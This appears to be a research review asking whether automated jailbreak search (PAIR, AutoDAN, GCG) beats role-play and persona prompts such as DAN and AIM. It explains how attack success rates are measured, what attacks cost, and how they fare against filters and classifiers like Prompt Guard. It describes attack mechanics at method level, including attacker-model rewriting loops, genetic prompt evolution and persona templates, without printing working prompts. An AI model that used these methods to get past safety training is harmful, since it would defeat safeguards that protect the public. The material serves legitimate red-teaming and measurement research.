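# Does attack complexity predict jailbreak success? Automated search compared with role-play and persona prompts

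## What is compared: jailbreaks, success rates and the senses of complexity

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some are texts that a person writes once, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. Others come from automated search, in which a program tries many prompts and keeps those that work. Researchers compare the two by attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of harmful requests that the model answers when attacked. Published rates do not show whether the more elaborate method succeeds more often, because "success" and "elaborate" each have several meanings.

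### What refusal training does

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word fragment in a vast quantity of internet text, then fine-tune it on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to push it toward responses that people prefer, according to a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025). In the later stages, they also train the model to refuse, by including harmful requests among the examples and rewarding it for declining them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes what the model learns as a binary choice between complying in full and refusing outright.

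The training does not delete what the model learned earlier. NIST lists a class of attack that removes refusals by fine-tuning the model again, which works only because the underlying ability is still there. The training teaches the model to refuse requests based on their apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts, with modestly different wording, that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering specification and refused the one that stated the aim more bluntly.

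Training models to refuse has been the most common approach to safety, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), but some developers now train them to give partial, safe answers instead. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward, so a clearly harmful answer received no reward however useful it was. A model trained this way may respond to an attack without refusing and still give the attacker nothing useful, so the absence of a refusal is poor evidence that the attack worked.

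### From a harmful request to a success rate

NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user and works through the ordinary input. Black-box attacks use only the target model's responses, while white-box attacks also use its internal values.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's task as a search for any prompt that gets the target to produce a response the judge accepts as fulfilling a given harmful goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as a transformation that takes the plain request and returns a new prompt or the same request unchanged. On this definition, the plain request is the simplest attack, and a more sophisticated one should succeed more often.

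A jailbreak experiment needs a list of requests, an attack, a target model and a judge. Chao and colleagues ran each attack on 100 requests, generated 150 tokens (word fragments) per response from the target with randomness switched off, and used another model, Llama-3-70B, to label each response a success or a failure. A judge can also be a person, a trained classifier or a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The choice of judge matters a good deal. When Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples, Llama-3-70B matched the vote 90.7% of the time and the phrase-matching rule 56%.

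Jailbreak studies repeatedly use three lists of requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that has since grown to 520, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 entries, including 200 short, self-contained "standard" text requests. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, 55 of them new and the rest from earlier sets. AdvBench is the least tidy of the three. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), several dozen of its entries make essentially the same request about bombs, and one asks for a music video, which no text model can produce. An attack that works on one bomb request will probably work on many of the others, so the duplicates give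 that topic too much weight in the success rate.

The rate itself has a general form, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out for *n* requests and at most *K* responses to each:

ASR(*K*) = (number of requests *i* with J(*qᵢ*, *yᵢₜ*) = 1 for at least one *t* ≤ *K*) ÷ *n*

Here *qᵢ* is the *i*-th request, *yᵢₜ* is the target's *t*-th response to the attack on that request, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. An attack on a request counts as successful if at least one of the *K* responses is a success.

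Suppose an attack makes up to five attempts at each of ten requests, stopping when it succeeds. It succeeds on three requests at the first attempt, two more at the third and one more at the fifth, and fails on the other four. If *K* attempts are allowed per request, the success rate is 30% for *K* = 1, 50% for *K* = 3 and 60% for *K* = 5, with the same attack, target and judge. Only six of the 34 responses (3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 4 × 5), or 18%, were successes.

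Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it counts goals reached, while most readers will take it to count attacks that worked. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR differently, as the percentage of test cases, meaning individual prompts, that elicit the harmful behaviour. If each of the 34 prompts in the example were a test case, their formula would give 18%, while counting goals gives 60%. A rate should therefore be reported with its *K*. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes this number in its notation, so ASR@20 is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within 20 target calls. A target call is one response generated by the target model, even if several arrive in a single batch.

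### Four senses of complexity

An attack can be complex in its text, its algorithm, its cost or the human skill behind it.

Text is the most visible of these and the hardest to put on one scale. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) applied a dozen measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, compressibility and predictability, to about 104,000 conversations from a pool of 2.2 million. Most of the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat, and successful attempts differed negligibly from unsuccessful ones on every measure. However, the labels are too crude to settle whether complexity predicts success. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when automatic scores rated both the user and the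 model as toxic, so they would miss a polite request for dangerous instructions that the model politely answered.

The algorithm is the procedure that produces the prompt. A template attack has almost no algorithm, since the attacker just pastes the request into a fixed text. A persona prompt is a template that asks the model to speak as a character without its usual restrictions. Repeated sampling adds a loop that resends the prompt, with the same or slightly altered wording, until one response succeeds. A search attack changes the prompt in response to feedback. PAIR, for instance, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

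The resources an attack uses can be measured in target calls, calls to the attacker model that writes the prompts, or raw computation. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, PAIR averaged between 30 and 88 target calls per request, depending on the target. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the white-box attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, used 256,000 because it tested 512 candidate suffixes at each of 500 steps. Some researchers convert all of an attack's computation into floating-point operations and report the total. He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot know that figure for a closed model, and that attacks with equal totals can make very different numbers of target calls. They prefer to count target calls, which every black-box attack must make and which providers limit and monitor, and to report attacker-model calls separately.

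None of these counts measures human skill. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses. Some combine several strategies, but each is a fixed template that can be built without a language model, so all 28 are algorithmically simple. Automated attacks can also depend on human skill. One method in the JailbreakBench comparison, a prompt combined with random search, needed only two target calls on average against the Vicuna model. It started from a template that its designers had optimised by hand, and Chao and colleagues did not count the calls spent on that preparation.

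A little human effort can sometimes succeed where automated search fails. One member of Zou's team took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each by hand, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

A jailbreak can be high on some of the four properties and low on others, as a persona prompt and a repeated plain request show. A persona prompt may run to several hundred words and go through revisions by many people before it works, but each use then takes only one target call. Nguyen and colleagues instead sent 50 AdvBench requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model. The text was plain, the algorithm was a loop and the method required no skill, but it used 5,000 target calls. Under a judge that scored answers for how specific and convincing they were, half of the requests succeeded at least once. In the same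 study's main benchmark, which sent each request once, none did.

| Attack | Prompt text | Algorithm | Target calls per request | Human skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Long, elaborate | Insert the request | 1 | In writing the text |
| Plain request, repeated | Unchanged | A loop | 100 | None |
| PAIR | Fluent prose | A second model rewrites the prompt | 30 to 88 on average | In instructing that model |
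| GCG | The request plus a short string of apparent nonsense | Gradient-guided search | 256,000 | None for each new request |

### The question and its rival answers

The dispute over automated search and persona prompts is mainly about the algorithm. The question is whether a search attack such as PAIR or AutoDAN reaches a higher ASR than a role-play or persona prompt when both are tested with the same requests, target model and judge. If it does, the lead may come from the search itself or only from the extra attempts. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the attacks at equal numbers of target calls.

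One argument for elaborate search is that it can keep changing a prompt after a model refuses it, whereas a fixed text cannot adapt. Search can also cover more situations. Mazeika and colleagues wanted automated attacks because people writing prompts by hand cannot explore the full range of situations a model might encounter.

The opposing view is that simple prompts do as well. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a competition in which people attacked a model by hand. Excluding one unusually easy task, "Do Anything Now" persona prompts had the highest success rate of any combined technique, at 31.8%. Because the attacks were hand-written, this is evidence that personas can work, but not that they match automated search. In a more direct comparison, He and colleagues ran eleven attacks under the same limit on calls to the target model and concluded that algorithmic complexity alone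 does not reliably predict how well an attack does.

Sceptics reply that most published rates cannot be compared. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the earlier literature on automated attacks, and showed that the length of the target's responses alone could change a rate by up to 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison sound when the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each measures its quantity accurately. If either condition fails, a rate of 90% for a search attack in one paper and 40% for a persona prompt in another may be no evidence about which is stronger.

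## How PAIR, AutoDAN and persona prompts work

PAIR, AutoDAN and persona prompts give the target model readable text, unlike GCG. They differ in who or what writes the text and whether the text changes after a refusal.

### PAIR: one model writes prompts for another

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, wanted something between hand-written jailbreaks, which take a lot of human work, and attacks like GCG, which take hundreds of thousands of target calls. They state the task as a search problem:

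find *P* such that J(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* ~ *q*(*P*)

Here *P* is a prompt, *q*(*P*) is the distribution of the target's responses to it, *R* is one response drawn from that distribution, and J is again the judge. The formula doesn't measure how close a failed prompt came to succeeding. PAIR gets that information by having the attacker model read the failed response.

The attacker model's system prompt (its standing instructions) states the harmful request, names a persuasive strategy and gives a few example prompts. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve and a new candidate prompt. The target receives only the candidate prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, and responds. The judge receives the prompt and the response and assigns a score. If the attempt failed, the program adds the prompt, response and score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes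 another prompt.

Each such conversation is called a stream. PAIR runs *N* streams of at most *K* rounds each on the same request, and stops when the judge accepts a response or every stream has reached *K* rounds. A request therefore requires at most *N* × *K* target calls. The usual setting is 30 streams of three rounds, or at most 90 calls. In the original experiments, the attacker sampled its outputs randomly and the target did not, so the streams differed because the attacker wrote different prompts.

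The wide, shallow layout came from a test with streams up to 12 rounds deep. Successes were most likely in the first or second round, and each later round helped less. Past 50 rounds the success rate fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. PAIR is therefore usually closer to thirty fresh attempts with a little revision than to one long refinement.

It is harder to tell how much the revision itself contributes, because every extra round is also an extra try. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR with a single stream on 100 HarmBench requests. Under the most successful attacker instruction, the ASR rose from 24% after one round to 69% after three against Mistral-7B, and from 35% to 75% against Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. If feedback did nothing and each round had the same chance of success as the first, three rounds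 could reach at most 56% on Mistral (1 − 0.76³) and 73% on Qwen3 (1 − 0.65³). The Mistral result is well above that maximum, while the Qwen3 result is about level with it. Two other attacker instructions gave the same pattern. Feedback therefore probably helped against Mistral, but there is no clear sign that it helped against Qwen3. With only 100 requests, chance could account for part of either result.

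PAIR's success rate also depends on which model fills each role. Against Vicuna, an open model with light safety training, Chao, Robey and colleagues succeeded 88% of the time with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. They suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a worse attacker, and note that open models are easier to keep to the required output format.

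The judge determines when a PAIR run stops. The team chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, mainly because it rarely misclassified harmless responses as jailbreaks. On 100 examples labelled by three experts, it wrongly accepted 7% of the failed attacks but missed 47% of the successful ones. A PAIR run with this judge can therefore continue after a person would have called the attack a success, which adds calls and also lowers the ASR if the run ends without another success.

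### What PAIR costs

The "twenty queries" in the PAIR paper's title refers to successful runs only. The paper reports an average of 10 queries to the target model per success against Vicuna, 23.7 against GPT-4 and 13.7 against Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. PAIR succeeded on only three of 100 requests against Claude-1, and the average leaves out the other 97, so the lower figure doesn't show that Claude-1 was easier to attack than GPT-4.

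The cost of an average request follows if each failed run used all 90 calls:

| Target | Successes out of 100 | Calls per success | Estimated calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 10.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 58 |
| Claude-1 | 3 | 13.7 | 88 |

The estimate for GPT-4, for example, is (48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90) ÷ 100. Counting only target calls also leaves out the work of the attacker model, which must write a prompt for each call. Even so, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents per request, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor.

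Later studies do not all run PAIR the same way. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) keeps the 30 streams of three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge inside the loop. He and colleagues ran PAIR as one chain of up to 100 prompts, each based on the previous response. This chain can run past 50 rounds, where performance dropped in the original experiments. The attacker models also differ, so the same drop may not occur, but a low score for PAIR at 100 calls may partly reflect the long chain.

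### AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm that starts from a jailbreak

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed AutoDAN to automate the writing of fluent prompts in the style of DAN, the "Do Anything Now" persona. Fluency matters because a simple filter can catch GCG's nonsense strings by their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Against Vicuna, GCG's prompts had an average perplexity of about 1,500, compared with 46 for the main version of AutoDAN and 23 for the hand-written DAN prompt.

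A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, then combines and alters the better ones to make the next generation. In AutoDAN, each candidate is a whole prompt. The search begins with one hand-written jailbreak, which GPT-4 rewrites into many versions of about the same length. These keep the original's meaning but vary its wording and sentence structure.

The score, or fitness, is the probability that the target will begin its response with a particular agreeing phrase. For a prompt *p*, a request *q* and an opening made of the tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the fitness is

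S(*p*) = log P(*r*₁ | *p*, *q*) + log P(*r*₂ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁) + … + log P(*r*ₖ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁)

Each term is the log of the probability that the target assigns to the next token of the opening. Unlike PAIR, the search can use this sum to rank two prompts that the target refuses, because the one that makes the agreeing phrase even slightly more probable scores higher. The fitness does not measure anything after the opening, so a prompt can score well and still lead to a useless answer.

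Each new generation then takes shape as follows:

1. **Selection.** The best 10% of prompts pass through unchanged. The algorithm draws parents for the remaining places at random, with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power S(*p*). Since S is a log-probability, a prompt that makes the opening twice as likely is twice as likely to become a parent.
2. **Crossover.** With a probability of 0.5, two parents exchange sentences at up to five break points.
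3. **Mutation.** With a probability of 0.01, GPT-4 rewrites a prompt, as it did for the first generation.

The main version also searches word by word. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smooths that score using the previous round's, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. It runs five rounds of word changes before each round of sentence exchange. Liu and colleagues added this step because the plain genetic algorithm stopped improving early.

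The search stops when the target's response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, or after 100 iterations. The paper reports two success rates, one based on the same kind of phrase check and the other on GPT-4's judgment of whether the response essentially answers the request.

AutoDAN's computation is hard to measure in target calls because most of it goes into scoring prompts, and scoring a fixed opening takes computation on the target without generating a response. The paper instead reports a time of about 715 seconds per request against Llama 2 on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 922 for GCG.

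### White-box original, black-box versions

The original AutoDAN needs the probability that the target model assigns to each token in a chosen opening of its response. It does not need gradients, which GCG uses to decide which tokens to change, but Liu and colleagues describe it as a white-box method because it needs more than the target's responses. They attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only by transfer, reusing prompts they had found on open models.

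Later comparisons often list AutoDAN with black-box attacks, but they must be running a different version, because the original fitness score can't be computed in a black-box setting. He et al., who tested only black-box attacks, used a version with a population of ten prompts, at most eight rounds, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker. When they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with another small model, Mistral-7B, AutoDAN's average ASR on HarmBench rose from 28% to 49%. None of the other six attacks that use an attacker model changed by more than about five percentage points. Results for this version, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence about the original.

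Sicheng Zhu and colleagues published a different method also called AutoDAN, also in 2023. It uses gradients to write a readable prompt one token at a time, rather than evolving a population of existing jailbreaks. It balances each token's readability against its effect on the target.

AutoDAN-Turbo is a third method, from a team that includes some of the original AutoDAN's designers. It uses an attacker model and works from the target's responses, so it is a black-box attack. It builds a library of strategies that worked and reuses them for new requests, so part of the computation is shared across many requests. Studies account for that computation differently. *Diagnose Before You Refine* describes a library of 55 strategies built beforehand, by attacking Llama 2-7B-Chat with 150 requests, and then frozen. He and colleagues judge the warm-up responses and count them toward the target-call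 budget. Below, "AutoDAN" alone means the genetic algorithm of Liu and colleagues.

### Persona prompts and fictional scenarios

DAN is the best-known persona prompt. A Reddit user posted it in 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and it grew into a series of related prompts. Each gives the model a role that competes with its refusal training.

During 2023, users collected such prompts on jailbreakchat.com. Chao, Robey and colleagues used ten of the most popular as a baseline for PAIR. The prompts on the site were typically 400 to 1,000 tokens long, and many were versions of DAN or of another family, AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian". An AIM prompt places its amoral character in a story, so the model writes fiction and plays a part at the same time.

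Other template attacks rely more on the fiction than on the character. DeepInception, from 2023, places the request inside a layered imaginary scene. This gives the model a reason to produce the content as part of a story, without needing to take on a new identity.

Role-play has remained common among ordinary users. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in almost 17,000 harmful prompts from two large collections of chatbot conversations. No researcher had asked these users to attempt jailbreaks. Role-play was among the most common themes, along with coded language and fictional characters.

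Each use of a persona prompt takes one target call. If the target's randomness is off, resending the same text produces the same response, so making more calls helps only if the attacker has another template. He et al. ran DeepInception as eight templates, tried in order until one worked, so it takes one to eight calls. If the randomness is on, an attacker can resend one template until it succeeds, but the attack then combines the persona prompt with repeated sampling.

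How a study summarises results from several templates can also bias a comparison. Chao, Robey and colleagues report the average success rate of a single template across their ten popular prompts, but they count PAIR as successful on a request if any of up to 90 attempts succeeds. This difference favours PAIR. They warn that the comparison is not necessarily fair, because they chose the most successful templates on the site, which favours the personas.

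The template group in the study by He and colleagues also includes CipherChat, which encodes the request, and CodeAttack, which presents it as programming. Neither depends on a persona, so a high score for the group doesn't necessarily mean that personas work.

### Where search and role-play overlap

PAIR and AutoDAN are automated searches, but both start from ideas that people supply.

PAIR has three versions of the attacker's instructions, which tell the attacker to use role-play, appeal to logic, or invoke an authority that endorses the request. Different streams normally use different versions, but Chao, Robey and colleagues also ran each version separately against Vicuna. Role-play did best, finding 82 of the 88 jailbreaks that PAIR found in all, so PAIR worked against Vicuna largely by writing role-play prompts. Authority endorsement was typically the weakest.

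The hand-written examples in the instructions also mattered. In a separate test against Vicuna, removing them lowered PAIR's success rate from 93% to 76%, and the prompts it wrote without them tended to be more direct and less creative. Removing the attacker's written assessment of each attempt lowered the rate only to 87%. The examples supply some of the human skill that a persona's author puts into the template.

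The advantage of role-play did not carry over to other models. Maple and colleagues ran the same three instructions with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, again with one stream of up to three rounds:

| Instruction to the attacker | ASR on Mistral-7B | ASR on Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 69% | 75% |
| Any of the three | 88% | 93% |

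Authority endorsement ranked first on both models, and role-play ranked last. The two studies used different targets, attackers, requests, judges and numbers of streams, so the reversal has several possible causes. It shows that the best instruction to give a search attack can vary, and that the results of a study with only one instruction may reflect that instruction as much as the search.

The last row of the table is high partly because the three instructions succeed on different requests, and partly because trying all three takes up to nine calls, compared with three for a single instruction. When both approaches were limited to three calls, trying all three instructions had no advantage. On Mistral, one attempt under each instruction reached 48%, while three rounds under a single instruction averaged 59%, so revising one idea worked better on average than trying three. On Qwen3, the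 two approaches were nearly equal, at 66% and 67%.

AutoDAN's debt to human writing is more direct, since its first generation consists of paraphrases of a DAN prompt. Liu and colleagues measured what this contributes on Llama 2, run without its usual system prompt, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success:

| Version | ASR on Llama 2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| DAN prompt as written, no search | 2.3% |
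| Basic genetic search, no DAN prompt | 27.3% |
| The same search, starting from DAN | 41.5% |
| With rewriting by a language model added | 56.2% |
| With word-level search added | 60.8% |

Search made a larger difference here than the DAN prompt. The DAN prompt almost always failed on its own, but starting from it added 14 percentage points to the basic search's success rate. The test does not show what search can do without any human idea, because the version without DAN also started from a simple role-play instruction. That prompt was about as long as the DAN prompt and told the model to act as an assistant that answers every question.

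AutoDAN's successful prompts also closely resemble one another. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* compared the meanings of successful prompts on a scale where 1 means identical. Across the requests on which each attack succeeded against Vicuna, AutoDAN's prompts had an average similarity of 0.97 and PAIR's had 0.53. Given 30 attempts at a request, AutoDAN almost never produced a second successful prompt that differed clearly from the first. It appears to refine one idea, whereas PAIR varies its wording and scenario much more.

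The text of persona prompts may even be more elaborate than that of PAIR prompts. The same study found an average of 6.6 jailbreak tactics per template in 666 user-made templates from a DAN collection, and 4.6 per prompt in 400 PAIR prompts. GPT-4 started from a list of tactics drawn from user-written prompts, which may have made tactics easier to spot in the templates. Even so, the figures don't suggest that machine-made prompts are more complex than human-written ones.

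A study that compares PAIR or AutoDAN with one DAN template is therefore largely comparing a search over simple ideas with a single simple idea used without any search. The search attack could score higher because of its feedback, its extra attempts, its choice of idea or the model that does the rewriting. Giving both attacks the same number of calls to the target model would control for the extra attempts, but isolating the effect of the search would also require starting both from the same idea.

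| Method | Access to the target | Target calls per request | Other models | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Responses only | Up to 90 in the usual setting | An attacker model and usually a judge model | The judge's score, through rewriting |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Not a natural unit: up to 100 iterations, mostly scoring | GPT-4, to rewrite prompts | The probability of an agreeing opening |
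| DAN or AIM persona | Responses only | 1 | None | Nothing during the attack |
| DeepInception, as a set of eight | Responses only | 1 to 8 | None, apart from a judge to decide when to stop | Nothing, apart from trying the next template |

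## The case that elaborate search wins

A persona prompt uses the same text for every request and every model. Once developers have seen it, they can train a model to refuse it or add a filter for it. A search attack writes a new prompt for each request and keeps changing it in response to the target, so there is no single text to block. If the developers add a defence, the attacker can run the search again with that defence in place. A persona may do well against a model whose developers have not responded to it, but on this view search should have the advantage against any actively defended model.

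### The original PAIR and AutoDAN results

The papers that introduced the two attacks reported the first results. Chao, Robey and colleagues ran PAIR in its usual setting, with up to 90 target calls per request, against seven models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. They also ran the ten popular jailbreakchat.com templates on all seven models, but they ran GCG, a white-box attack, only on Vicuna and Llama 2.

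| Target | PAIR | Hand-written templates (average of ten) | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% | – |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% | – |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 0% | – |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% | – |

PAIR succeeded on about half of the requests against the GPT models and on 73% against Gemini, which the team believed no automated attack had jailbroken before. The templates also worked on several models, including Vicuna, where they matched GCG with a tiny fraction of the resources. All seven targets date from 2023 or the start of 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

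The results only partly fit the argument. PAIR's largest leads were on Gemini and GPT-4. Although PAIR adapts to a model's refusals, it hardly ever succeeded on Llama 2 and the Claude models, which the researchers describe as strongly fine-tuned for safety, so it had almost no lead there.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 AdvBench requests and compared it with the hand-written DAN prompt that its search starts from. Each cell of the table below gives the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase, followed in brackets by the share that a GPT model judged to have answered the request.

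| Target | DAN prompt | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 34% (34%) | 98% (92%) | 97% (88%) |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% (35%) | 98% (94%) | 98% (98%) |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 2% (3%) | 61% (66%) | 45% (43%) |

AutoDAN's lead over DAN is about 60 percentage points on each model and changes little with the choice of judge. But AutoDAN could read the target's token probabilities, which the user of a persona prompt cannot, and it ran a separate search for every request. The Llama 2 figure also comes from a test without the model's system prompt. When Llama 2 had a robust system prompt, the genetic algorithm performed poorly, a problem Liu and colleagues compare to a vanishing gradient. The search needs some candidates to score better than others, so it has little basis for choosing among them when the target rejects them all almost equally firmly.

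### Seventeen attacks, with and without defences

If the argument is right, personas will fail once developers know them. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *JailbreakRadar*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They ran 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions from 16 categories of use that AI providers prohibit. Most of the iterative attacks could modify a prompt up to 50 times per question. GPT-4-Turbo judged each response on three points, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 95% of 640 responses.

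Without added defences, AIM, the best-known persona, did about as well as automated search. It averaged 62% across the nine models, compared with 64% for PAIR and 65% for TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a relative of PAIR that branches into several rewrites and discards the weaker ones. AIM beat PAIR on five of the nine models, scoring 99% on GPT-3.5 and 100% on DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the test. The other two personas, both versions of a "developer mode" prompt, averaged 43%, barely above the 42% for questions sent with no attack.

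AIM's average includes two models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, on which it never succeeded, although both answered 39% of the same questions when asked plainly. Chu and colleagues infer that these models recognise the template and refuse any question that comes with it, which is what the case for search predicts.

PAIR's lowest score on any model was 41%, on Llama 3.1, where plain questions scored 39%. The average is misleading because the question set includes many requests, such as help with political campaigning, that models readily answer. PAIR's rewriting often made those less likely to succeed. In five categories, including illegal activities and malicious software, no plain question succeeded against Llama 3.1. Across those five, PAIR averaged 28% and AIM, a well-known persona prompt, averaged zero. However, a less familiar fixed template that encodes the request and dictates the style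 of the answer also averaged 28%.

Chu and colleagues then added eight defences, first one at a time, then all together. The defences included a perplexity filter, a reminder to the model to behave responsibly, and several classifiers that look for harmful or manipulative text. One classifier was Prompt Guard, a small Meta model that looks for jailbreak prompts.

| Attack | How it gets its prompts | No defence | Prompt Guard alone | All eight defences |
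|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Fixed persona | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Search from a known jailbreak | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | Random search added to a hand-written template | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Gradient search, no starting jailbreak | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by an attacker model | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | Branching rewrites by an attacker model | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Disguise with harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |

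The AutoDAN and GCG figures cover only the five open models. LAA was the strongest attack in the assessment until Prompt Guard reduced its success rate to zero.

These results support PAIR and TAP but not search in general. AutoDAN and LAA are both searches, and they failed as completely as AIM because their prompts still resembled the human-written text they started from. GCG needs no such text, but its strings of apparent nonsense are easy to detect, and the perplexity filter alone cut its rate to 9%. PAIR and TAP write varied, natural prose that resembles neither kind of prompt. DrAttack kept the highest rate of all, and Chu and colleagues class it as an obfuscation method rather than a feedback-driven search. Under these defences, an attack's success depended more on whether its prompts looked unusual or familiar than on how elaborate its algorithm was.

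PAIR's remaining 16% may also overstate the attack's effect. PAIR had lost three-quarters of its successes, and some of those left may be on questions that needed no jailbreak, since models answered 42% of the questions without any attack.

Developers can also block a template by updating the model. Chu and colleagues repeated their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version. The personas and most of the encoding attacks then largely stopped working, while PAIR was the only attack that did not decline. TAP and GPTFuzz, a search that mutates human-written templates, stayed fairly stable. GPT-4 kept the same version throughout, and only two attacks became slightly less effective on it. This is good evidence that templates can suddenly stop working, though it comes from one update to one model, and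 OpenAI did not announce what it had changed.

### When the attacker can adapt to the defence

An attack can survive a defence without adapting to it. Chao, Robey and colleagues took the prompts that PAIR had found on undefended models and tested them unchanged on defended ones. With a perplexity filter, the ASR fell from 48% to 40% on GPT-4 and from 88% to 81% on Vicuna. SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several randomly altered copies of a prompt, reduced it to 25% on GPT-4 and 39% on Vicuna. GCG's ASR on Vicuna fell from 56% to 5% or less under either defence. PAIR's prompts held up better because they were ordinary prose. Rerunning the search against the defended models might have raised PAIR's ASR again.

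In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recently published defences, tailoring the attack to each one and using a lot of computation. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the 12 defend against prompt injection, in which text planted by a third party redirects a model, so the results are not all jailbreak rates.

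The finding shows that a defence can block every known prompt and still fail against an attack designed for it. It is stronger evidence for adapting attacks than for automating them, because the adaptive attackers included people, some of them participants in a red-teaming competition, as well as programs. Nasr and colleagues also say that expert humans routinely outperform existing automated attacks. A person who rewrites a role-play after each refusal is also adapting, so the argument only puts someone who reuses an old persona prompt unchanged at a disadvantage.

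### A better attacker model makes a better search

Someone running PAIR can swap in a more capable attacker model without changing the rest of the method. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, and Crescendo, which spreads a request over several conversation turns. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and a judge not used in the attacks graded every response.

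Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, which would have made some capable models look like weak attackers. The team therefore first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. The median curve across targets was

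logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

where *a* is the attacker's exam score, *t* is the target's, and logit(*p*) means log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The formula uses the best of the four attacks for each pair. Applied to a target that scores 50%, it gives the following predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 62% (about the strongest attacker in the study) | 51% |

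Every row uses the same attacks and the same number of attempts, and only the attacker model changes, so testing a search method with a small attacker model can badly understate what the method can do. Panfilov and colleagues give Crescendo as an example. In their tests it did worse than PAIR and TAP on the same number of queries, and they attribute its original success to its designers' use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

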